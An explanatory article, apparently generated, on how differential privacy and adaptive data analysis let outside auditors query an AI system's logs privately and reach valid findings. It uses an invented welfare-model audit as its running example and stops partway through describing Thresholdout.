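# Adaptive data analysis and differentially private interactive querying for AI audits

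## What is an interactive AI audit, and what must it keep secret?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by an outside party, such as a regulator, an academic research group or a specialist firm. The auditor checks how the system behaves in use, for instance whether it makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. The evidence usually sits with the developer, the company or public body that built or runs the system, and developers have been reluctant to give outsiders access. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) attributes this reluctance to concerns about user privacy, system security and the value of intellectual property, which it accepts as legitimate.

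In an interactive audit, the data stays where it is, and the auditor sends queries to software called the answering mechanism, which computes on the data and returns answers. The auditor can read one answer before choosing the next query. However, every answer reveals something about the data, and an auditor who repeatedly queries the same data can end up with findings that reflect only chance patterns in it. Two branches of mathematics address these problems. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much the answers can reveal about any single record. Adaptive data analysis studies when conclusions remain reliable even though earlier answers influenced later queries.

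### An example: auditing a benefits model

Suppose a welfare agency runs a model that flags benefit claims as suspect. A caseworker checks every claim afterwards and notes whether it was in order. After a year, the agency has a log of 10,000 records, one for each claimant. Each record holds the model's decision, the caseworker's finding and ten yes/no facts about the claimant, such as whether the claim came with translated documents. A regulator suspects that the model wrongly flags some groups more often than others.

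The regulator sends a query for the number of legitimate claims that the model flagged. The answering mechanism, which runs where the log is stored, computes the true count, adds a random number and returns the sum. The regulator sees only the transcript, which is the full sequence of queries and answers, and never sees a record from the log.

The case is invented, but it closely resembles one in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), where a regulator audits a screening model through noisy statistics about subgroups. Burnat and Davidson cite the 2020 US census as a working example of noisy statistics under a fixed privacy limit, but they add that such precedents are not evidence that anyone already audits AI harms this way.

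A simpler version, without the random number, exists as working software. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for this kind of access, demonstrates it in the tutorial *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. The developer loads a log of users' exchanges with GPT-2, an early language model, and a mock copy with the same columns but made-up values. The auditor uses the mock copy to write a program that scores the model's replies for toxicity, then submits the program. The developer reads it, runs it on the real log and releases the result.

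The approval step controls which questions get an answer, but it doesn't limit what several approved answers reveal together. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes the standard way to exploit this, called a differencing attack. On the benefits log, the attack takes two queries: how many claimants did the model flag, and how many claimants other than Mr X did it flag? Each query covers thousands of people and looks harmless, but if the answers are 1,200 and 1,199, the model flagged Mr X.

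Dwork and Roth give two reasons to doubt that the developer can solve this problem by watching for such pairs of queries. First, refusing to answer a query can itself disclose information. Second, checking each new query against all the earlier ones can be computationally infeasible, and if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that can do it at all.

The EU's AI Act instead gives authorities the material and binds them to secrecy. Under Article 12, high-risk systems (broadly, those in sensitive uses) must be able to record events automatically. Article 21 lets a competent authority request these logs, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Article 74, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, gives market surveillance authorities full access to training, validation and testing data, where appropriate through remote tools.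 They get source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets. An answering mechanism, by contrast, limits what the auditor receives. This matters most for outside researchers, who lack these legal powers and whom developers have less reason to trust.

### Queries fixed in advance and queries chosen along the way

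With a fixed list, the regulator writes down every query before seeing any answer. It might ask for the number of wrong flags for each value of the ten yes/no facts, or 20 counts in all. Anyone can check that the regulator did not keep querying until it found a problem, and the regulator can repeat the same list every year. But if the counts show too many wrong flags among claimants whose first language is foreign, the regulator has found a disparity without learning its cause.

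An adaptive query is one that the auditor chooses after seeing earlier answers. The regulator now takes the foreign-language group and splits it by the other nine facts, which takes 18 more counts. The wrong flags cluster in claims with translated documents. With another 16 counts within that smaller group, the regulator traces them to claims filed on paper. It has used 54 counts in all to find a fault that the agency can repair. A fixed list covering every group that three of the ten facts define would need 960 counts. But because the regulator follows the largest disparity at each step, it will miss a group whose disparity appears only when several facts are combined.

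An auditor limited to a fixed menu of query types can still choose queries adaptively, but from a narrower range. OpenMined objects to ordinary programming interfaces because researchers can ask only what the interface's builders foresaw, so a company would have to keep hiring engineers to extend it.

### Three possible secrets

The claimants are the first people who could be harmed if the log were disclosed, because it shows who came under suspicion. Similarly, a chatbot's log shows what its users typed.

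The developer's training data may describe quite different people, or contain text and images that the developer licensed or would rather not discuss. The model's behaviour depends on what it learned from these data, so an auditor who asks only about its behaviour can still learn something about them.

An audit must also keep secret the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, along with code, design choices and other trade secrets. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that developers withhold them because rivals could copy the model and because, once copies circulate, the developer can't see how people use them or stop a dangerous use. Giving people access through an interface avoids this because the developer can withdraw that access.

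### Structured transparency

The general idea behind such interfaces is called structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask et al., 2020) starts from what it calls the copy problem, which is that whoever shares information loses control over what the recipient does with it. Other problems make this worse. The fact the recipient needs often comes bundled with others, as when a driving licence shown as proof of age also reveals an address. The recipient may not be able to tell whether the sender edited the information. Giving everything to a trusted overseer adds another party that could misuse it, and that overseer then needs oversight too.

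Their framework has five components, which in the benefits audit would come to this:

| Component | In the benefits audit | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The regulator computes on the log without seeing it | Secure hardware, encrypted computation |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the answers to a claimant | Differential privacy |
| Input verification | The regulator can check that the log is genuine | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
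| Output verification | The regulator can check that the mechanism ran the query as written | Cryptographic proofs of computation |
| Flow governance | Agreed parties, perhaps including a claimants' association, decide which queries run | Computation that needs several parties' consent |

Differential privacy covers only one item in the table, output privacy. It doesn't check the input, so a mechanism can protect every claimant's privacy while answering from a doctored log. OpenMined's simplest set-up, for example, has no input verification, so the auditor has to trust that the developer loaded the real log.

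In a *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), OpenMined argued that these tools let a developer decide only whether a particular question deserves an answer, rather than whether to trust a researcher with sensitive data. This simplifies the decision, and small trials, including one with the video platform Dailymotion, have shown the workflow in operation. But in a differencing attack, two questions may each deserve an answer even though the pair does not, so somebody has to keep track of the whole transcript.

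### Privacy and validity

Privacy is about what the auditor learns about the secret, while validity is about whether a finding holds for the population the data come from. Here, that population is all the claims the model handles, including next year's. The population error is the difference between an answer and the true value in that population.

An audit can achieve either without the other. A regulator who holds the complete log and asks a single planned question gets a sound estimate, but the claimants get no privacy. A mechanism that ignores the log and always returns 1,000 is perfectly private but useless. Harder cases fall in between. For example, a noisy count can be close to the true count in a log from one unusual month but far from the truth about the year.

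*A Primer on Private Statistics* (2020) points out that much of the early computer science work on differential privacy tried to estimate a property of the dataset rather than of the underlying population. An accuracy theorem guaranteeing that the noisy answer is close to the exact answer on the log therefore applies only to the dataset.

### The definition of differential privacy

The theory is simplest for statistical queries, also known as linear queries. A statistical query applies a function to each record and asks for the average or the count over all records. For example, the function could be 1 for each claimant whose claim was sound but flagged by the model, and 0 for everyone else. A false-positive rate, the share of sound claims that the model flagged, is the ratio of two such counts. The median age is not a statistical query.

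Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record. (In Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, one of the two has an extra record; Burnat and Davidson have the two differ in one audit record. For a simple count the choice makes no difference to the noise.) An answering mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

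Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the mechanism's random choices, not from the data. The inequality must hold in both directions, since D and D′ can be swapped. A small ε means the mechanism behaves almost identically on either log.

With δ = 0, the version in Dwork's tutorial, an output that is impossible on one dataset must be impossible on all of them. This rules out exact answers, because one log gives 1,200 with certainty and its neighbour gives it with probability zero, which no factor e^ε can raise to one. A positive δ relaxes the rule for rare events, but it must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A mechanism that published each record in full with probability 1/10,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/10,000, but on the benefits log it would expose one claimant on average.

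The amount of noise a query needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most its true answer can change when one record changes. A count has sensitivity 1, and an average over n records of a function between 0 and 1 has sensitivity 1/n. Laplace noise is drawn from a distribution that peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Adding it to the answer, with its scale set to the sensitivity divided by ε, gives ε-differential privacy with δ = 0.

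Gaussian noise needs a positive δ. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, a count gets noise with a standard deviation of 10.6, against 2.8 for Laplace noise at the same ε. Gaussian noise is more useful when a mechanism releases many answers, because its thin tails make the combined privacy loss easier to limit.

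### One noisy count

Suppose the regulator asks how many claims the model flagged, and the true answer is 1,200. The sensitivity is 1, so with ε = 0.5 the mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale 2. If the noise drawn is 3.4, it returns 1,203.4. The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t/2), so the answer is within 6 of the truth about 95% of the time. With 10,000 records, an error of 6 shifts the flagged share by 0.06 percentage points.

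If one claimant's record changes from flagged to not flagged, the true count becomes 1,199. The mechanism could still have returned 1,203.4, with noise of 4.4 instead of 3.4. That output is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely under the original log as under the changed one, and no output has a larger ratio. Suppose an official knows the other 9,999 records and assigns a 50% probability to the model having flagged the last claimant. After seeing the answer, the official would raise that probability to 62%.

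This assumes one record per claimant. If each person could have up to five claims in the log, one person could shift the count by 5. Giving that person the same protection would require noise of scale 10. With noise of scale 2, the factor would be about 12.

The noise hardly matters for the log as a whole. If the 10,000 claims are a random sample of the model's work, the 95% margin of error on a flag rate of 12% is about 0.64 percentage points, roughly ten times the effect of the noise. In a group of 40 claimants, however, an error of 6 amounts to 15 percentage points. OpenMined concedes in its Senate statement that differential privacy works poorly on platforms with few users, but answers that the most influential systems have very many. An auditor looking for harm to a small minority still has this problem on a large platform.

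The regulator can round the answer, divide it by 10,000 or combine it with other noisy answers to get a false-positive rate, all without further privacy loss for the claimants. Under this property, called post-processing, a computation on a differentially private output causes no further privacy loss unless it uses the original data again. This holds even if an attacker runs the computation and draws on other databases.

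The differencing attack now fails because the gap between the two noisy counts has a standard deviation of 4, and the attacker is looking for a difference of only 1. But if the mechanism answered both queries 400 times with fresh noise, averaging the answers would expose Mr X's data. Dwork and Roth state the general rule that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, and it applies to every technique.

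The audit therefore has a privacy budget, which is the total privacy loss, stated as ε and δ, that all answers together may cause. When the auditor has used it up, the mechanism stops answering. The simplest composition rule adds up the ε of each answer, so a total of ε = 5 allows ten counts like the one above. The 54 counts of the adaptive search would bring the total to ε = 27, and e^27 is a factor of about 500 billion, which is too large to protect anyone. To stay within ε = 5, the mechanism would have to raise the noise scale from 2 to 10.8 on every count, though tighter composition rules can reduce the noise needed.

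The size of the budget, ε, is not determined by mathematics, and Dwork calls the choice a social question. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the data controller, the regulator or the audit agreement sets the total, and the auditor divides it among the statistics. NIST, the US standards agency, considers differential privacy fairly mature but thinks it has too few standards. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), by Near, Darais and colleagues, to help organisations judge vendors' claims. A buyer can learn little from the label "differentially private" without knowing ε, δ and what counts as a record.

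### Facts about the whole group

Differential privacy hides the influence of any one record, but not what is true of everybody. In Dwork's example, Mary is a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding would have harmed her whether or not she took part. In the benefits audit, the regulator may publish that the model wrongly flags 40% of valid claims with translated documents. A neighbour who knows that Mr X sent in translations can then guess that he came under suspicion, even if his record was never in the log.

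The 2020 US census led to a public dispute over whether this is a breach of privacy. Kenny and colleagues used differentially private census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions appeared as accurate as those from the 2010 census data, and the team concluded that the new system might not protect everyone. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that such a predictor captures a relationship between name, place and ethnicity, which no single respondent's answers determine. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the related point that if privacy is judged by comparing an observer's beliefs before and after a release, all general knowledge gained from the release counts as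 a violation.

The reply is right about what the definition means, but it is little comfort to a claimant whose whole group has come under suspicion, and adding noise does not prevent that harm. Whether to ask such a question at all is a matter for flow governance.

Because of the same limit, this kind of budget does little to protect the developer's secrets. How often the model flags claims from a given district is a property of the whole log, as are the patterns a rival might use to reconstruct the model's rules. Noise that hides one claimant barely obscures them. The budget also doesn't protect the people in the training data. Their records are not in the log, and changing one of them could alter the model and with it thousands of logged decisions, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change to one logged record.

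## Why can follow-up questions mislead an auditor, and how does differential privacy prevent it?

An auditor who keeps querying the same log can reach a false finding even if every answer is correct. This is easiest to see in data that contain no real patterns.

### A prediction rule built from coin flips

Suppose a dataset has n records, each with a yes/no label and k yes/no attributes, and a fair coin decided every value. No attribute helps to predict the label, so any prediction rule will be right half the time on new records. An analyst who doesn't know this uses k statistical queries to ask how often each attribute agrees with the label, and the answering mechanism returns exact answers. The analyst then builds a rule in which every attribute votes on the label, reversing the votes of attributes that agreed with it less than half the time. Finally, the analyst asks how often the rule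 is right on the same records.

To work out the answer, write yes as +1 and no as −1. An attribute's correlation with the label is then the average of their product over the n records. This is an average of n coin flips, so it behaves like a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, and its absolute value is √(2/(πn)) on average. Once the analyst has chosen the signs, every attribute leans towards the right label by that amount, on these records only. The k votes on a record add up to a lead of k√(2/(πn)) for the right label on average, with a standard deviation of about √k. The rule is right when the lead is positive, which has probability

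Φ(k√(2/(πn)) / √k) = Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If there are as many attributes as records, this comes to Φ(0.80), so the rule appears to be 79% accurate when its true accuracy is 50%. With 10,000 records, the apparent accuracy is 60% for 1,000 attributes and only 51% for ten. With 10,000 attributes, the first 10,000 answers are typically all within about 2 percentage points of the truth. The last answer, the rule's accuracy, is off by 29 points because the rule adds up thousands of small errors that would otherwise cancel out.

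*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a version with normally distributed attributes, in which the analyst finds a false correlation of exactly √(2k/(πn)). In a milder variant from *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017), the analyst drops the attributes that did worse than chance instead of reversing them, and the rule still looks better than it is.

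Exact answers can mislead an auditor after only two queries. Smith points out that an analyst can design the first query so that the last decimal places of its answer encode every record in the dataset. The analyst can then ask what share of records match one of those decoded from the first answer. The result is 100% on the dataset but close to zero in a large population. Rounding the answers prevents this trick but doesn't solve the problem in general, because the coin-flip analyst only needs to know whether each answer is above or below one half.

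### How the error grows with the number of queries

The table shows how the largest population error among k answers grows, omitting constant factors. Data splitting means dividing the records at random into k parts and answering each query on a part not used for any earlier query.

| Queries and answers | Largest error | Records needed for error α |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact answers | √(log k / n) | log k / α² |
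| Adaptive, exact answers | √(k / n) or worse | at least k / α² |
| Adaptive, data splitting | √(k log k / n) | k log k / α² |
| Adaptive, calibrated Gaussian noise | k^(1/4) / √n | √k / α² |

For 100 queries on 10,000 records, the four formulas give 2, 10, 21 and 3 percentage points. A fixed list of queries can be very long because its length enters the formula only through a logarithm. Adaptive queries with exact answers lose this advantage. Splitting the data restores validity but leaves each query with only 1/k of the records. Setting aside a single holdout doesn't avoid the problem either, because an auditor who reuses the holdout is again choosing queries based on its earlier answers.

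The last row may seem odd, since noise makes each individual answer less accurate. In the coin-flip example with 10,000 records and 10,000 attributes, chance moves each agreement rate away from 50% by about half a percentage point. Suppose the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The noise is ten times larger than these chance deviations, so the signs the analyst reads are almost random, and the rule's accuracy on the dataset drops from 79% to 53%. However, every answer is now off by about 5 points, including answers to queries that were never at risk.

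### The transfer theorem

If a mechanism is differentially private and its answers are close to the exact values on the sample, its answers are also close to the population values, no matter how the analyst uses earlier answers to choose new queries. Researchers call this the transfer theorem. Dwork and colleagues proved the first version in 2014. It assumes the records are independent draws from the population.

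Nikolov and Lucas (2018), in *Adaptive Data Analysis via DP*, give a short proof of a simple form of this result. The proof treats the analyst and the mechanism as one algorithm that reads the log and produces a query. The analyst sees only private answers, so by post-processing the combined algorithm is as private as the mechanism. If we replace one claimant's record in the benefits log with a fresh draw from the population and run the algorithm on the changed log, the query it chooses doesn't depend on that claimant's original record. The claimant is then like any other member of the population with respect to that query, so the probability that the query counts the claimant equals the query's population value.

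Under differential privacy, putting the claimant's record back, as in the real case, can raise the probability by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Averaging over all claimants shows that the query's value on the log exceeds its population value by at most e^ε − 1 + δ in expectation. The same argument in reverse limits how far it can fall below the population value. For ε = 0.05 and a tiny δ, the limit is about 5.1 percentage points.

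That limit covers one query, but an audit has many, and the auditor cares about the one with the largest error. The proof therefore uses a hypothetical monitor who knows the true population, reads the whole transcript and picks out that query. The monitor never looks at the log, so this choice is also post-processing, and the limit applies to the worst query too. If the noisy answers are within α of the exact ones on the log, the largest population error is at most α + e^ε − 1 + δ on average.

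A bound on the average error still allows a large error in the one audit an auditor runs. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, strengthened the bound by letting the monitor watch about 1/β separate audits, each with its own log, and report the worst error. If a single audit failed with probability far above β, the monitor would almost always find a failure. But the monitor's choice is also differentially private, and they show that a private choice finds a failure with at most a constant probability below 1. Each audit's failure probability is therefore at most of order β.

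Their theorem shows that if a mechanism is (α, αβ)-differentially private and its answers are within α of the sample values except with probability αβ, then its answers are within a constant times α of the population values except with probability of order β. The number of records needed for k queries falls from about √k/α^2.5 in the 2014 version to about √k/α². The theorem also covers queries that are not averages, such as the error rate of the best small decision tree, as long as one record can change the answer by at most 1/n.

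*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof that needs no monitor. Suppose that after the audit, someone replaces the log with one drawn at random from all the logs that could have led to the same transcript, each with its probability given that transcript. This leaves the joint probabilities of logs and transcripts unchanged, so answers that were very likely to be accurate on the old log are equally likely to be accurate on the new one. The mechanism gave those answers before the new log was drawn, so they can't depend on which log was chosen. They can be this reliable only if each is close to its query's average value over the logs that could have been drawn.

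The argument so far has used only accuracy, and privacy bounds the remaining gap. A private transcript reveals little about any one record, so the average over the possible logs stays within about e^ε − 1 of the population value. The exact bound adds the two gaps together. If β is the probability that some answer misses its sample value by α or more, then for any positive c and d, the largest population error exceeds α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d with probability at most β/c + δ/d.

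The theorem also explains the fourth root in the table. Suppose each answer gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. One record can change an average by at most about 1/n, so each answer has a privacy loss of about 1/(nσ), and the total loss over k adaptive answers is about √k times that. The noise adds an error of about σ, and by the transfer theorem, overfitting adds about √k/(nσ). More noise increases the first error but reduces the second, and their sum is smallest when σ is about k^(1/4)/√n.

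A privacy budget that seems reasonable for protecting data can be far too large to guarantee an audit's findings. With a total ε of 5, the bound e^ε − 1 is about 147, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. The noise still helps in such an audit, as the coin-flip example shows, but the theorem gives no guarantee. For it to guarantee an error of at most a few percentage points, the total ε must be no more than a few hundredths.

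### Short answers and max-information

A mechanism can also keep findings valid without adding noise, by giving short answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows why. If all the answers before a certain query fit into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible sequences of answers, so an auditor who follows a given strategy can arrive at no more than 2^b different queries. For each of these queries, if fixed in advance, the value computed from the log differs from the population value by more than α with probability at most 2e^(−2α²n). The probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most 2^b times that bound. The error therefore grows roughly as √(b/n).

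The regulator's search in the benefits log took 54 counts over 10,000 records. Expressed as shares of the log, and with 95% probability for all 54 at once, the guaranteed errors are:

- 2 percentage points if the regulator had fixed all the queries in advance;
- 14 points with data splitting, which leaves 185 records for each query;
- about 12 points if the mechanism rounds every answer to a whole percentage;
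- 4.5 points if the mechanism only tells the regulator whether each share is above a set threshold.

Short answers don't protect privacy. A one-bit answer to "Did the model flag Mr X?" reveals his result, while a noisy count reveals very little about him even when printed to ten decimal places. An auditor who needs only valid findings can either limit the length of answers or add noise, but only noise also protects the claimants' privacy.

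Dwork and colleagues brought the two methods together in 2015 with a measure called max-information. Let X be the dataset and Y the output. The max-information between them is the smallest number m such that, for every possible dataset x and output y,

Pr[X = x | Y = y] ≤ 2^m · Pr[X = x].

Seeing the output makes no dataset more than 2^m times as probable as before. The approximate version allows this bound to fail with a small probability β. The probability of any bad event, such as a misleading log, is then at most 2^m times what it would be if the auditor had chosen the query without seeing the data, plus β.

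An output with N possible values has approximate max-information of at most log₂(N/β) bits. For an ε-differentially private mechanism (with δ = 0) and independent records, the limit is

log₂e · (ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(2/β)/2)) bits.

With 10,000 records, ε = 0.05 and β = 1%, the limit is about 30 bits. If the auditor chooses a query after seeing the private answers, its value on the records is within 3.6 percentage points of its population value with probability at least 98%. If the records may depend on one another in any way, the limit rises to εn · log₂e, or 721 bits. Later work extended the limit for independent records to mechanisms with a positive δ, such as Gaussian noise, though with a higher failure probability.

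The bits of max-information from successive steps add up, so an audit can combine noisy counts with yes/no answers and still have an overall guarantee. Max-information also covers significance tests, which are not statistical queries. After 10 bits, a test must use a threshold of 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, to keep its false-alarm rate at the usual 5%. Smith shows why the more familiar Shannon mutual information, an average over outcomes, is a poor substitute. An auditor who knew only that the mutual information was at most 10 bits could guarantee only that the false-alarm rate at the same threshold was at most 77%.

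### How many records the guarantee needs

Adding noise scales better than splitting the data, but splitting does better on small datasets because of the constants in the bounds. Jung and colleagues say that the earlier theorems beat splitting only on enormous datasets, and they give an explicit formula for Gaussian noise. The table below applies their formula to an audit that requires a 95% probability that all answers are simultaneously within 10 percentage points of the truth.

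| Records | Queries with data splitting | Queries with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 | 2 |
| 146,000 | 310 | 310 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,800 | 11,500 |

The guarantee is practically useless for the benefits log. The 54-count search would need about 21,000 records with splitting and about 57,000 with noise. A 10-point margin is also loose for a count that covers one small group.

These guarantees hold even for the worst possible analyst, so actual errors may be much smaller. In the coin-flip example, noise of 5 points on 10,000 records kept overfitting to 3 points after 10,000 queries, although the theorem covers only two queries. For a large platform with 146,000 records, the formula calls for less noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. The same noise also gives users strong privacy, with a total ε below 0.1 and δ at one in a billion.

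*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2019) presents Guess and Check, a method meant to recover some of the lost accuracy. The mechanism answers from one part of the data, attaches a guessed margin of error, and tests the guess against the other part. If the two agree closely enough, the analyst receives the guess and its margin. If not, the mechanism records a failure and requires stricter evidence from then on, because each failure increases the number of possible transcripts. According to Jung and colleagues, the certified margins are often orders of magnitude smaller than the theoretical ones.

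### The barrier at about n² queries

Gaussian noise keeps the error constant for up to on the order of n² queries. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient mechanism can stay accurate for slightly more than n³ adaptive queries on every population. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to about n², which the noise mechanism already reaches.

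Hardt and Ullman prove their result with an attack that recovers the records one at a time. It uses a fingerprinting code, which cryptographers developed to trace pirated films and software. A distributor marks each copy differently, using marks that still identify at least one buyer if several mix their copies. In the attack, each record corresponds to a buyer. The analyst sends about n² queries built from the code, and if the mechanism answers them accurately, its answers identify one record in the sample. The analyst then leaves that record out of the next batch and repeats the process. Encryption hides how the queries treat records outside the sample, so the mechanism can't use that information to defeat the attack.

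After almost n batches, the analyst knows all but a handful of the records. The mechanism then has, in effect, a sample of only those few records, and the analyst can easily find a query that it answers badly. Hardt and Ullman conclude that an efficient mechanism that stays accurate for so many queries must let an analyst reconstruct nearly the whole dataset, so past the barrier an audit can't have both valid answers and any reasonable form of privacy.

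The result depends on two conditions that matter for audits. First, records must have so many attributes that the number of possible records grows faster than any fixed power of n. A record in the benefits log holds twelve yes/no values, which allows only 4,096 different records. For data this simple, slower mechanisms such as private multiplicative weights can answer far more queries, because they can keep track of every possible record. Logs of chatbot conversations have far too many possible texts for that. Second, the analyst in the attack must already know a great deal about the population, including the secret key behind the queries. A real auditor who had designed the population wouldn't need to query a log to learn about it.

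For 10,000 records, n² is 100 million queries, more than any human auditor will send, though an automated one might. The proven guarantees cover far fewer queries. In the table above, the number of queries with noise is only one or two hundred-millionths of n². No one has shown that Gaussian noise is the best choice for smaller numbers of queries, and in 2017 Smith described the gap between the known limits as an open problem. For 10,000 queries on 10,000 records, leaving out constants, noise gives an error of 10 percentage points, while the general lower limit is 1 point. Bassily and colleagues note that no differentially private mechanism can manage with substantially fewer records, so any large improvement has to come from outside differential privacy.

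### Records that depend on one another

The n² figure assumes that records are independent, but in audit logs they often aren't. In the benefits log, members of one household may file similar claims, and one caseworker's habits affect hundreds of findings. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) study this case in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*.

When records depend strongly enough on each other, even a single planned query can fail. If every record in a log is a copy of the same value, nobody can tell from the log what other values the population holds. The paper therefore allows only concentrated queries, meaning those whose average on a fresh log would almost certainly be close to their population value. If the auditor fixes the list of such queries in advance, exact answers are enough.

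Adaptive queries are much harder to answer. Rapoport and colleagues construct a log in which, for n = 10,000, 100 different records each appear 100 times. Each query concerns the possible values of only one of the 100, so that record can change the average by at most one percentage point, and the query counts as concentrated. An analyst can still use the answers to work out the records one by one. Against this analyst, a mechanism that adds noise fails after on the order of n queries, compared with n² for independent records. Ignoring constants, that is a drop from 100 million queries to 10,000 for a log of 10,000 records.

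They also prove, using techniques from differential privacy, that suitable noise works for nearly that many queries. This almost settles the question for mechanisms that add independent noise from a fixed distribution to the exact answer. The negative result doesn't cover other designs. An auditor could also limit the dependence beforehand, for instance by keeping one claim per household, but this would make the log smaller.

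### Populations that are partly known

The hardness results apply to mechanisms that must work for every population. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) shows that a mechanism can do much better if it has some information about the population. Huh's mechanism needs a reference distribution that it and the analyst can both sample from. The real population must also be dense, meaning that no record is more than 1/λ times as common in it as in the reference distribution.

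The condition holds with λ = 1/2 if the distribution of the inputs is known and only a yes/no label is unknown. An audit fits this description if the test cases come from a published generator and the labels are the model's decisions. The benefits log would fit only if the agency could supply a good statistical model of who files claims.

The mechanism answers queries from a compact sketch of the population and corrects the sketch with the real data only when the sketch is too far off. Huh proves that this happens at most about 1/(λα²) times, however many queries arrive. A short list of corrections is therefore enough to reproduce the whole audit, so the counting argument for short answers applies. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, as it does for a fixed list of queries, and the mechanism runs efficiently.

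However, the number of records needed also grows with 1/(λα⁴). For an error of 10 percentage points and λ = 1/2, this factor alone is 20,000. If the constants in the two formulas were equal, the mechanism would need fewer records than Gaussian noise only after more than ten million queries. Its privacy protection is also weaker, because it is not differentially private. It prevents an attacker from using its answers to find a description that fits exactly one record, which is the "singling out" risk in EU data protection law, but only if the number of possible correction lists is small enough relative to the number of records.

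### Auditors who aren't trying to cheat

Most of these limits assume an analyst who does everything possible to make the mechanism fail. A regulator has no such aim, so the danger might be mostly theoretical, and some research supports this view. Jung and colleagues suggest that some analysts may overfit less than the worst-case limits allow because the values of their queries, averaged over all the logs that could have led to the transcript, are closer to the population values than those of the worst possible query. They also cite Zrnic and Hardt, who derived better guarantees for analysts who are not fully adaptive, and Feldman and colleagues, who found that reusing test data does less harm when a model chooses among many categories instead of two.

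The coin-flip analyst wasn't trying to cheat. Choosing promising variables and combining them is normal practice, but the statistician David Freedman showed in 1983 that it produces apparently significant regressions from pure noise. Dwork and colleagues point to Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on one hidden test set, while a second, unused set decides the final result. Comparing the two scores often reveals significant overfitting to the first set. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues warn in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) that data exploration tools let users test many hypotheses with a few clicks, usually without noticing.

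An honest regulator can make the same mistake. Suppose the model wrongly flags 5% of claims in every group, so there is no disparity, and each of the ten yes/no facts divides the claimants evenly and independently of the others. The regulator splits the claimants by each fact, picks the group with the highest rate, and repeats this twice within the chosen group using the remaining facts. The search ends with a group of about 1,250 claimants whose measured rate is around 6.8%. This rate is nearly three standard errors above 5%, so it would count as a clear finding under an ordinary significance test that ignored the search.

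In this case, the regulator has a simple remedy that doesn't need differential privacy. Whatever the answers are, the search can only reach the 1,160 groups defined by one, two or three of the ten facts. If the regulator sets the threshold as though it had tested all of them, an excess in a group of this size has to be more than about 2.5 percentage points to count, so 1.8 points isn't enough. Dwork and colleagues note that when the data are sufficient for every query in a limited class, it makes no difference whether the analyst chooses among those queries adaptively.

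However, the regulator must commit to the list before the audit starts, and the audit will miss any fault outside it. If auditors can submit any program they like, as in OpenMined's set-up, nobody can list the possible queries in advance. The auditors then need fresh data, short answers or noise, or a new sample to confirm what they find.

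## How does a reusable holdout work?

With a reusable holdout, an auditor explores one dataset freely and uses a second, protected dataset only to check the results. An ordinary holdout becomes unreliable once its answers influence later queries. To address this, Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout in 2015. It compares each query's results on the two datasets and releases new information only when they disagree.

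### Thresholdout step by step

Suppose the welfare agency can release 10,000 records of claimants who agreed to this, while the log of 10,000 other records stays protected. Thresholdout takes five inputs:

- a training set, which the auditor may analyse in any way (here, the released records);
- a holdout, which only the mechanism can read (here, the log);
- a threshold T, the largest gap between the two that counts as agreement, say 4 percentage points;
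- a noise scale σ, say 0.25 percentage points;
- an overfitting budget B, the number of disagreements the mechanism will correct before it stops, say 10.

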